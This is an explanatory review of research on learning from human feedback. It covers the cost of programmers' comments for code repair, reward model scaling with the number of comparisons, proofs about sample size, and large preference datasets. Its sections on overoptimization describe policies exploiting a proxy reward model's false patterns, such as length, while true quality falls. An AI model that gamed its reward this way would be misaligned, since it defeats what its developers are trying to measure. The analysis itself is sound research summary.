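These totals are too high in one respect, because they cover both the comment and the annotator's repair, and the method needed human repairs for only 44 tasks. They may also be too low, because only 195 of the 321 tasks sent to annotators produced a usable annotation. Annotators could skip a task if every program needed extensive correction, and the researchers discarded annotations with a wrong comment, a failing repair or too many changes. If all 321 tasks had required the full time and pay, 172 usable comments would have taken about 127 hours and $6,500.

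Commenting may not have been cheaper than repairing the programs by hand. Training on the annotators' repairs of the same 78 tasks gave 33%, and those annotations took at most 35 hours and cost at most $1,794. Once a repair model exists, 100 comments yield about 61 training programs, so commenting saves money only if it takes less than about 61% of the time a manual repair takes. Chen and colleagues argue that a comment is often less work, since a repair can involve restructuring code, reading documentation and testing, but they timed commenting and repairing together. The saving is probably small for a beginner's exercise with a one-line fix, but it could be substantial in a large software project.

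### How firm the ten-point gain is

The standard-error formula for a single attempt at each of 100 tasks gives 4.4 points for the score of 26% and 4.8 points for the score of 36%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(4.4² + 4.8²), or 6.5 points. The 10-point gain is then about 1.5 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

That calculation is too pessimistic, first because each model made 30 attempts per task. The variance of a single attempt, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts: V, which comes from some tasks being harder than others, and W, which comes from luck on the attempt. With 30 attempts at each of n tasks, the standard error becomes

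√((V + W/30)/n)

so luck on individual attempts almost disappears. The pass@10 scores give a rough idea of V. If the original model had a 26% chance on every task, ten attempts would solve 95% of tasks, but they solved only 59%, so difficulty must vary a great deal. Assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions), V makes up about half the variance for each model. The standard error of the difference falls to about 4.6 points, and the gain is a little over 2 standard errors.

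The second reason is that both models attempted the same tasks, which cancels out much of the luck in the choice of tasks. If the models' success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is about 3 standard errors. The actual correlation is unknown because Chen and colleagues don't report results for each task.

The gain over the original model is therefore probably real. The 3-point lead over training on human repairs is not convincing, and the two methods have the same pass@10. The researchers report one result per method and no measure of how much results vary between training runs. They also didn't vary the number of human comments, so the experiment can't show whether 40 would have been enough or whether 1,000 would have added much.

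### Why a comment can teach more than a comparison

The annotators read only failed programs. A correct/incorrect label would have been "incorrect" for all 30 attempts at the task, and no comparison could have included a working program. The comment about positive numbers identifies the mistake and how to fix it.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song et al., 2026) shows, in a simplified model of early training, that if a fraction ε of attempts succeeds, reliably estimating even one component of the training update can take on the order of 1/ε attempts. That is about a thousand attempts for a task the model solves once in a thousand tries. A comment can help the model reach a working program much sooner, so comments should be most valuable on tasks the model almost never solves, which are the tasks Chen and colleagues chose.

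The extra information is useful only if a model can act on it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could remove specified offensive words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. Chen and colleagues used their 44 worked repairs to get around this weakness, but their repair model still succeeded less often when a comment covered several bugs.

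Scheurer and colleagues also used the method on summaries of Reddit posts, where they did vary the number of comments. They measured approval, meaning how often people preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. The model trained on 5,000 comments was preferred 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for an existing instruction-tuned model. The model trained on only 100 comments did worse than the existing one. In an earlier study, 100 comments had been enough, but the researchers had written those themselves and often stated what the summary should include. The later comments came from many hired annotators and were more varied, which may explain the difference.

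The same annotators compared two summaries of each post, so the experiment also tests comments against comparisons as training data. A reward model trained on the comparisons, which chose the best of 64 summaries from the existing model, beat training on the comments at every dataset size. Using both raised the rate to 50.8%. The test doesn't isolate the type of feedback, because the two methods started from different models and the reward model needed 64 summaries for every one delivered. It does show that comments don't guarantee a better result, even though they contain more information.

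Chen and colleagues' method is closer to training on a verifiable reward than to RLHF. The researchers define a target in which programs with higher reward have higher probability, but the reward is the result of the unit tests, and people help the model find programs that pass them. The method is not strictly RLHF because nobody compared two programs, there was no reward model of human judgment, and the final step was ordinary fine-tuning on correct programs.

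### Written feedback with stronger models

Human comments also helped GPT-4, a much stronger model than CodeGen, repair its programs. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), 16 programmers wrote a total of 80 comments, two on each of 40 failed programs by GPT-4. Their comments led to 1.58 times as many successful repairs as GPT-4's own, and the relative advantage was larger on harder problems. Of GPT-4's 80 comments, 32 were inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The experiment did not train GPT-4 on the comments, so it doesn't show whether doing so would have improved its first attempts.

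Most training experiments from 2025 and 2026 get their written feedback from software or another model. The experiment closest to Chen and colleagues' is in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and the model's own successful solutions. Fine-tuning on successful repairs, essentially the 2023 method, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 42.7%. Reinforcement learning from pass/fail results alone reached 41.2%, so the 2023 method still worked but had little advantage over training on a much simpler signal.

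A newer method reached 48.8%. It gives the model the feedback, calculates how this changes the probability of each token (word fragment) in the earlier attempt, and trains the model to make the same changes without the feedback. Its advantage over pass/fail training grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with pass/fail training. Training used a random half of the tests that determined the final score, so these accuracies come from a less strict evaluation than one with fully hidden tests.

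Song and colleagues found a similar ranking on logic puzzles and mathematics, with no code. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote comments for an 8-billion-parameter one. Their main method was less effective when the comments were replaced with only "correct" or "incorrect", and fine-tuning only on good repairs did worse than the newer methods. On one kind of puzzle, accuracy was 37% with reward alone and 80–88% with comments, but on a mathematics benchmark it rose only from 53% to 55–57%. Some of the benefit may be knowledge passed from the larger model.

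Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, had GPT-4o comment on programs and mark their good and bad parts, then rewarded or penalised each part separately. They report that this worked better than reinforcement learning with one score per program. Their reward model for code learned from 9,000 annotated programs, more than fifty times the number of comments that Chen and colleagues needed, though the annotations took no programmers' time.

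A comment's usefulness may depend more on what its writer knows than on whether the writer is human. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, had one copy of a model comment on another copy's mistakes after seeing the correct answer or the test results. This weakens the case for paying people to write comments when answers or test results are available. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models still left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of these comments, so strong models in 2025 were also limited by their ability to use feedback.

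In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on what people wrote in 14,000 real conversations, where users had replied to a chatbot's answers. On a set of difficult mathematics and coding prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 14.0 to 15.5, but a 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Another model judged the answers, so the scores measure approval. Few of the users had set out to diagnose a bug.

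None of these experiments repeats Chen and colleagues' test with programmers' comments on a stronger model's code. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that it remains unclear when written feedback reduces the amount of data a model needs. A repeat would probably cost more per comment, because Chen and colleagues' annotators averaged 27 minutes on beginners' exercises, and most of current models' failures are on tasks that take a skilled programmer much longer to understand.

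## How reward models improve with the number of comparisons

Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with paid programmers at ten dataset sizes would be expensive. Two research teams avoided the expense by replacing the labellers with a large reward model, the gold model, and treating its score, the gold reward, as an answer's true quality. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then selected answers that scored well on the proxy. Because the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could check whether the selected answers were better. Nobody judged the answers or tested any programs in either experiment, so the results measure simulated approval.

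### The 2,000-comparison threshold

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, and kept another 10,000 for validation. The prompts were a broad mix of written instructions. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, itself trained on human feedback, labelled the comparisons. It always labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors.

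With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

The validation losses show that the proxies were weak near the threshold. The loss is the average logarithmic penalty used to fit reward models, so a proxy that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

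| Training data | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 50.4% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 50.5% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 52.0% |

One pass over 8,000 different comparisons substantially raised the gold reward of the selected answers, but four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the same amount of training, did not raise it at all. The small proxies therefore lacked data, and more training on the same comparisons could not make up for it.

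A thousandfold increase in the proxy's size did not move the threshold much, though Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their set-up. The threshold itself may also be specific to that set-up. Anthropic's formula for its chat data gives an accuracy of about 66% at 2,000 comparisons, well above chance, if it holds for so small a dataset. But Anthropic's reward models had already learned from other comparisons taken from websites, which probably helped. Human-labelled datasets also differ in how quickly accuracy rises with size, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports no consensus on how many comparisons a good reward model needs.

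### Overoptimization

A proxy that beats chance can still do harm if a developer relies on it too heavily. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N: sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100 candidates, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. The proxy score of the selected answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

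With 30,000 candidates, the proxy chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. Results for single questions are erratic, and the trends appear only in averages over many questions. Still, the example is a reminder that the gold reward is also only a model's estimate.

On average, the gold reward rises at first as N grows and then falls. Gao and colleagues describe the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. (The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.) The gain in gold reward is then

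best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts the rise. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak gain is 1, at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to about 1,400 candidates. With a better proxy, each step of optimization therefore yields more, and the developer can take more steps before the answers get worse.

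Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

Errors in the proxy can be random noise or false patterns, which hold in the training data but not elsewhere. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, about half of any gain in proxy score is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It can fall only if the proxy has learned a false pattern. For example, if longer answers were better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length, and strong optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data. More comparisons should reduce the noise, but they correct this false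 pattern only if some of them contain overlong answers.

In this experiment, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the damage but did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's mistakes any sooner.

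More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But α and β changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the proxy's size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data.

### The square-root-log law

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed such a formula in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

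√min(ln M, K)

Their argument starts from a simple model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy picks answers independently of their rewards, so its average gain is zero.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the data can be used to find the best of the 2M answers. We then need to calculate how far the best of n normal draws lies above the mean.

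Write "max" for the largest of the n draws, measured from the mean, and E for an average over many repetitions. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t × max)] ≤ n × exp(t²σ²/2)

The left inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right one holds because the largest of n positive numbers cannot exceed their sum, and each of the n terms has an average of exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

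E[max] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n). For 1,000 draws this is 3.7 standard deviations, a little above the true average of 3.2. Setting n = 2M gives a maximum gain of σ√(2 ln 2M).

The KL budget imposes a similar limit. Roughly speaking, a policy that may move K nats from its starting point can pick out the best of about e^K samples. Putting n = e^K into the same formula gives σ√(2K). Both limits apply, so

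gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln 2M))

Aouad and colleagues also consider the case where only a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt, which replaces 2M with 1 + 2pM.

They then show that a developer can come close to this limit by choosing about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair. This takes about M comparisons and reveals the full ranking, so the developer can pick the best answer. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for large M the gain is about 71% of the upper limit. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank the answers by how often each one wins. The noise averages out as the number of opponents grows, and the gain still grows at the same rate.

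The law implies that the KL budget should grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-N sampling means ten times as many candidates. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

When the amount of data is the limiting factor, the gain follows √(ln M):

| Comparisons | √(ln M) | Increase over the previous row |
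|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | |
| 2,000 | 2.76 | 0.23 |
| 20,000 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 | 3.49 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 0.06 |

Going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons improves a reward model about 12% more than going from 20,000 to 200,000, and it takes 18,000 new labels instead of 180,000. On average, each new label in the smaller expansion therefore improves the model about eleven times as much.

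### A sweep from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Their proxies started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training prompts were 1,000 questions that users had asked chatbots on a public comparison website, and 325 of them were about coding. For each prompt, a small chat model wrote 600 answers, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons.

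For each proxy, they ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. This slightly overstates a proxy's performance, because finding the best N requires the gold reward. A developer without a gold model would have to estimate the best N from additional human judgments.

They then fitted four curves, each with two adjustable constants, to ten proxies of the smallest size. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for.

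| Curve | Gain from 20,000 to 200,000, relative to 2,000 to 20,000 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.89 times | 0.992 |
| log M | equal | 0.990 |
| √M | 3.2 times | 0.803 |
| M | 10 times | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, a statistical test found no difference between √(log M) and log M, but for the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M). A developer can mostly ignore the distinction, because every tenfold increase in data gives a similar improvement under either curve.

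In a second set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them, close to the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and workers disagreed. The same curve still fitted, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, although log M fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear. Their simulated noise is easier to learn from than human error because it is independent from one comparison to the next and falls mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, whereas people can share a misconception and make the same mistake every time.

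The theory explains the experiment less well than the fit suggests. In the theoretical model, comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset. In the experiment, every test answer was outside the dataset and belonged to a new prompt, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. The proxies improved because they learned general features of good answers, which the theory leaves out. The gold rewards were also not exactly normal, with longer tails on the low side for four prompts that the researchers examined. The law is best treated as a curve that fits well between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a suggestive theoretical argument to support it.

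The researchers in this sweep used best-of-N and reweighted a fixed set of sampled answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning, but neither method trained a policy. Real training may capture less of the gain. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning improved results much less than best-of-N did with the same reward model, on average across four benchmarks of mathematics, science and code.

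### Whether the threshold appears in the newer data

The newer results make it unlikely that the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, is useless below 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues spaced their ten proxies evenly in √(log M), which puts about three of them at or below 2,000. If those three had been equally poor and the gain had then risen in a perfectly straight line, R² would have been about 0.96, but it was 0.992. An earlier threshold is possible, because a flat stretch ending at about 1,100 would have given 0.991. In the noisy runs, the fit is loose enough that a threshold at 2,000 is also possible.

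The lack of a clear threshold is surprising, because the small runs in this sweep had very little variety. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding whole prompts with 300 comparisons each, and they updated the proxy once per 600 comparisons. The smallest run therefore had one update on two prompts, and a run of about 2,000 comparisons would cover only six to eight prompts in three or four updates. One possible explanation is that the Qwen3 models had learned much more in their original training than the GPT-3 models Gao and colleagues used, and so needed only a few examples to turn that knowledge into a score.

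The design also makes the comparison counts hard to apply elsewhere. Hou and colleagues found that extra training data improved a reward model more when it came from new prompts than from more answers to the same prompts. If that holds here, 2,000 comparisons on 2,000 prompts would improve a proxy more than 2,000 comparisons on seven prompts, and a developer with varied prompts might reach a given gain with far fewer labels than the sweep used. The smallest runs are particularly hard to interpret because they had few comparisons, few prompts and few updates. Gao and colleagues separated the number of updates from the amount of data by repeating the data, but the newer sweep did not do this.

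A team with fewer than 2,000 comparisons may therefore still get a usable reward model, but it should test the model on held-out comparisons before using it to train a policy.

### Proofs about sample size

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, approached the problem without simulated labellers. They assumed that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer. In a language model, these could be the numbers in its last layer. Learning the reward then means estimating d weights. They proved that a suitable method finds a policy whose shortfall from the best possible reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

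C × √((d + ln(1/δ))/M)

They also proved that no method can improve on the √(d/M) rate in the worst case. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

This formula gives a rate but no usable number, because C depends on how well the comparisons cover the answers that matter and on how widely the rewards vary. It is also hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' threshold. Larger models have more features in their last layer, so by the formula alone they should need more comparisons, but the threshold hardly changed with model size. This may be because pretraining leaves only a few features that matter for the reward, whatever the model's size.

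More comparisons don't help every method. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which fitting a reward model and always choosing the highest-scoring answer falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however many comparisons are used. This happens because an answer that appears in few comparisons can get the highest score by luck. They propose a pessimistic method that subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score, so it chooses a rarely compared answer only when the evidence for it is strong. In the same example, this method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons. They see the first method's failure as an explanation for the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

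A KL penalty can replace this pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This limit prevents the policy from shifting all its probability to one overrated answer. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best penalized policy then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving ε takes twice as much data rather than four times as much.

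That faster rate applies to learning the best policy under the penalty, which may be far from the best policy overall. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for learning from new comparisons during training also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak. For learning from a fixed dataset, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a proof that the faster rate requires data that adequately covers the answers the best policy would give, so a developer who has compared only mediocre programs cannot count on that rate.

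For InstructGPT, OpenAI split labellers' rankings of several answers into pairs. Zhu and colleagues found that fitting each whole ranking at once extracts more information from a large dataset.

Zhu and colleagues' formula measures the distance to a fixed best policy, so the benefit of more data eventually runs out. Under the square-root-log law in Aouad and colleagues' model, more comparisons bring more answers to choose from, and the gain has no ceiling. The sweep provides some evidence for distinguishing the two. If the results lay exactly on the √(log M) curve, a curve that levels off in proportion to 1/√M would fit them with an R² of only about 0.89. But a curve that levels off more slowly, in proportion to 1/M^0.1, would be almost indistinguishable from the law over this range. The sweep therefore does not establish that the gains continue far beyond 300,000 comparisons.

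### Gold reward and working programs

About a third of the prompts in Aouad and colleagues' sweep concerned code, but the gold model is unreliable at identifying working programs, and a proxy that copied it perfectly would make the same mistakes. NVIDIA (2025) reports that the gold model chose a correct program over an incorrect one 69.3% of the time on one benchmark and 66.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

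The scores match those of a reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), so the two are almost certainly the same model. It was trained on about 32,000 human comparisons, 8,857 of them about code. The people who judged the code had worked as software engineers and were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as the usual criteria. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons was worse at recognizing correct programs, scoring 65.5% and 54.8% on the same benchmarks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the judges also considered style, while the benchmarks measure only correctness.

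The gold model also favors longer answers. Across a benchmark of chat, mathematics, code and safety questions, it scored a short correct answer higher than a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. Best-of-N with thousands of candidates gives such a bias many chances to affect which answer is chosen. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect this problem, because it treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition.

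Gold reward is still somewhat useful as a sign of correctness. Suppose that a code model solves a task half the time and that a reward model that is right 68% of the time chooses between two independent attempts. Both attempts work in 25% of cases, and exactly one works in 50%. The chosen program works 25% + 0.68 × 50% = 59% of the time, a gain of 9 percentage points over a single attempt. The calculation does not extend to large N, where the reward model may be choosing among many working programs and a few broken ones that are long and well commented.

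Hou and colleagues measured correctness after training a policy, but with only one amount of reward-model training data. Their reward model learned from human preferences and from correct/incorrect labels for mathematics and code. On LiveCodeBench, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 21% to 24%, while GRPO, a related algorithm, left it at 21%. Reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take nearly 900 tasks, if the models before and after training attempted the same tasks and their outcomes differed on 10% of them.

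## Gains from larger preference datasets in practice

Simulated labels are cheap enough for researchers to test a reward model at ten dataset sizes. Real labels cost more, so the evidence on them is less complete. Most of that evidence measures how often a reward model's predictions match labels left out of its training. When the labels are people's preferences, this measures approval. Two teams also tested the programs that their trained policies wrote.

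### About one point per doubling

In an early test of how much more data helps, OpenAI trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). The models came in seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, close to the rate in Anthropic's chat data, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

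At 1.1 points per doubling, a gain of ten points takes about 9.1 doublings, or roughly 550 times the data. Starting from 64,000 comparisons, OpenAI would have needed about 35 million. Labelling the original training set took thousands of hours, so labelling the larger one would have taken over a million hours.

More data may not have been able to raise accuracy by another ten points. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. The labels were also unusually careful. In an earlier project, labellers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company responded by hiring about 80 contractors, paying them by the hour rather than by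 the summary, and checking their agreement with the researchers throughout. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 63% in Anthropic's chat project.

For code, it helps to convert reward model accuracy into working programs. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, and a reward model with accuracy a picks between two independent attempts. The chosen program works with probability

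p² + 2p(1 − p)a

so each extra point of accuracy adds 2p(1 − p) points to the pass rate. If p is 50%, that is half a point. A 2-point rise in the pass rate then takes 4 points of accuracy, or about 12 times as many comparisons at OpenAI's rate. If p is 90%, the same rise takes 11 points of accuracy and about 1,100 times as many comparisons. The calculation assumes that accuracy at recognizing working programs grows as slowly as accuracy at predicting preferences between summaries, which nobody has shown. It does suggest why more comparisons are a slow way to improve a model that already solves most of its tasks.

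### Llama 2 and its 1.4 million human comparisons

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons of helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 chat models. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers, and said how much better it was. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the dataset as it grew over 14 weekly batches, and their accuracy was still rising with the last batch.

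Other papers often give the size of this dataset as 2.9 million comparisons, but that total includes seven public datasets, which contain about a million pairs from Stack Exchange and 33,000 synthetic pairs. The test of dataset size used the weekly batches, so it shows continued improvement up to about 1.4 million comparisons.

Further improvement required far more comparisons. The first four batches contained about 89,000, and the dataset then doubled four times to reach its final size. At OpenAI's rate, those doublings would have added about 4.4 points. The last three weeks alone added 642,000 comparisons, which did not quite double the dataset.

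Part of this effort went into keeping the reward model accurate as the chat model changed. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those in the older comparisons, and Meta warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without training on the newer answers. Meta therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest version before each new round of training. A developer who doubles a dataset this way improves accuracy somewhat and also gets some protection against a decline, but a single accuracy curve does not show how much each contributes.

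The reward model's final accuracy looks low for such a large dataset. It matched annotators' choices on 63.2% of new helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Close pairs also became more common as the chat model improved. Meta argues that the clear-cut pairs matter most for training the policy. This argument is less reassuring for code, where a working program and a broken one may differ by a single character and look almost equally good to a reader.

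Meta also states that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the chat model. Its human evaluation of the finished models measured approval and had no prompt category for programming, so it could not test this claim for code.

### Which dataset, and how clean

If every doubling brings so little, a different dataset may help more than a larger one. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin compared four public datasets by training reward models of about 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on parts of each. People provided the preferences in Anthropic's chat comparisons and a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, while a language model labeled UltraFeedback. The fourth, SafeRLHF, contains about 30,000 preferences about safety.

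Doubling the amount of preference data helped most with SafeRLHF, where it raised accuracy on the dataset's own held-out comparisons by 2.4 to 4.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones did. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10–25% of other datasets such as Anthropic's, depending on the model. The 95% figure overstates progress because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the final accuracy was 70%, a model at 95% of it would be right 66.5% of the time and would still lack about a sixth of the improvement over guessing.

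The researchers also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. More data often made no difference to the score and sometimes lowered it. In one example, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. The safety category evidently explains this result, since SafeRLHF led there at every sample size. Anthropic's dataset was consistently ahead in the reasoning category, which mixes mathematics and code. The example therefore shows the value of relevant data rather than a general advantage for small datasets.

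The reasoning result is weak evidence about code. The comparison doesn't report a separate code score within the reasoning category, and the researchers say that when they tested the effect of mistaken labels, most of their models were too poor at reasoning tasks for the differences between them to be informative. Chat comparisons with hardly any code are also unlikely to be the best available training data for judging programs.

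In that test of mistaken labels, Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. They report that performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but their figures for 30% support a more cautious reading. At that level, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. A model that had been right 70% of the time would fall to between 66.5% and 55%, and 55% is close to guessing.

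Simple arithmetic explains why random mistakes do limited damage. If people prefer answer A with probability p, and a share f of labels is reversed at random, A appears as the winner with probability

f + (1 − 2f)p

When 30% of labels are reversed, an 80% preference for one answer over another appears as a 62% preference. The preferred answer still wins more often than not, so a reward model with enough data can still rank the two correctly. The number of votes needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its distance from a tie. Reversing 30% of labels cuts that distance from 30 points to 12, so detecting the preference takes about six times as many votes. With 40% reversed, it takes 25 times as many.

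The reward model's scores also move closer together, and the researchers saw its predicted probabilities shrink towards 50% as they added mistakes. In the example, the score difference between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.49. If the developer leaves the KL penalty unchanged, the policy's incentive to prefer the better answer falls to about a third of what it was. Accuracy does not measure this change, so two reward models with the same accuracy can train a policy quite differently.

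### Tens of millions of pairs, few of them labelled by people

The largest open preference dataset of 2025 relied mostly on machine labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. About a third of the pairs were about coding. In more than 99% of the collection, a language model wrote the prompt, the answers or both.

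People worked only on an early stage of fewer than a million pairs, and language models labelled some of those. Human labels therefore make up at most about 4% of the final dataset. In each round of this stage, the researchers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. They then found pairs similar to those it got wrong and had language models label them, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the process continued on the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human work.

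Adding more preference pairs helped only when the researchers checked the pairs first. In a test on an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, which was trained on a seed set of about 80,000. With checked pairs, accuracy rose steadily as they added more. After about 290,000 checked pairs, one training run passed the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times larger.

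Liu and colleagues also measured how much the human checking contributed. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score on reward model benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3 points. Language models given similar human-labelled examples did 0.9 points better than those without.

The benefit depended heavily on what the people had to work with. The same annotators labelled three similar groups of pairs under different conditions:

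| Human labelling | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a machine-written description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this test, reward models trained on the three groups differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain means little. The largest gain is well outside that range and suggests that a developer with a fixed budget could benefit more from equipping labellers well than from asking them for more quick judgments.

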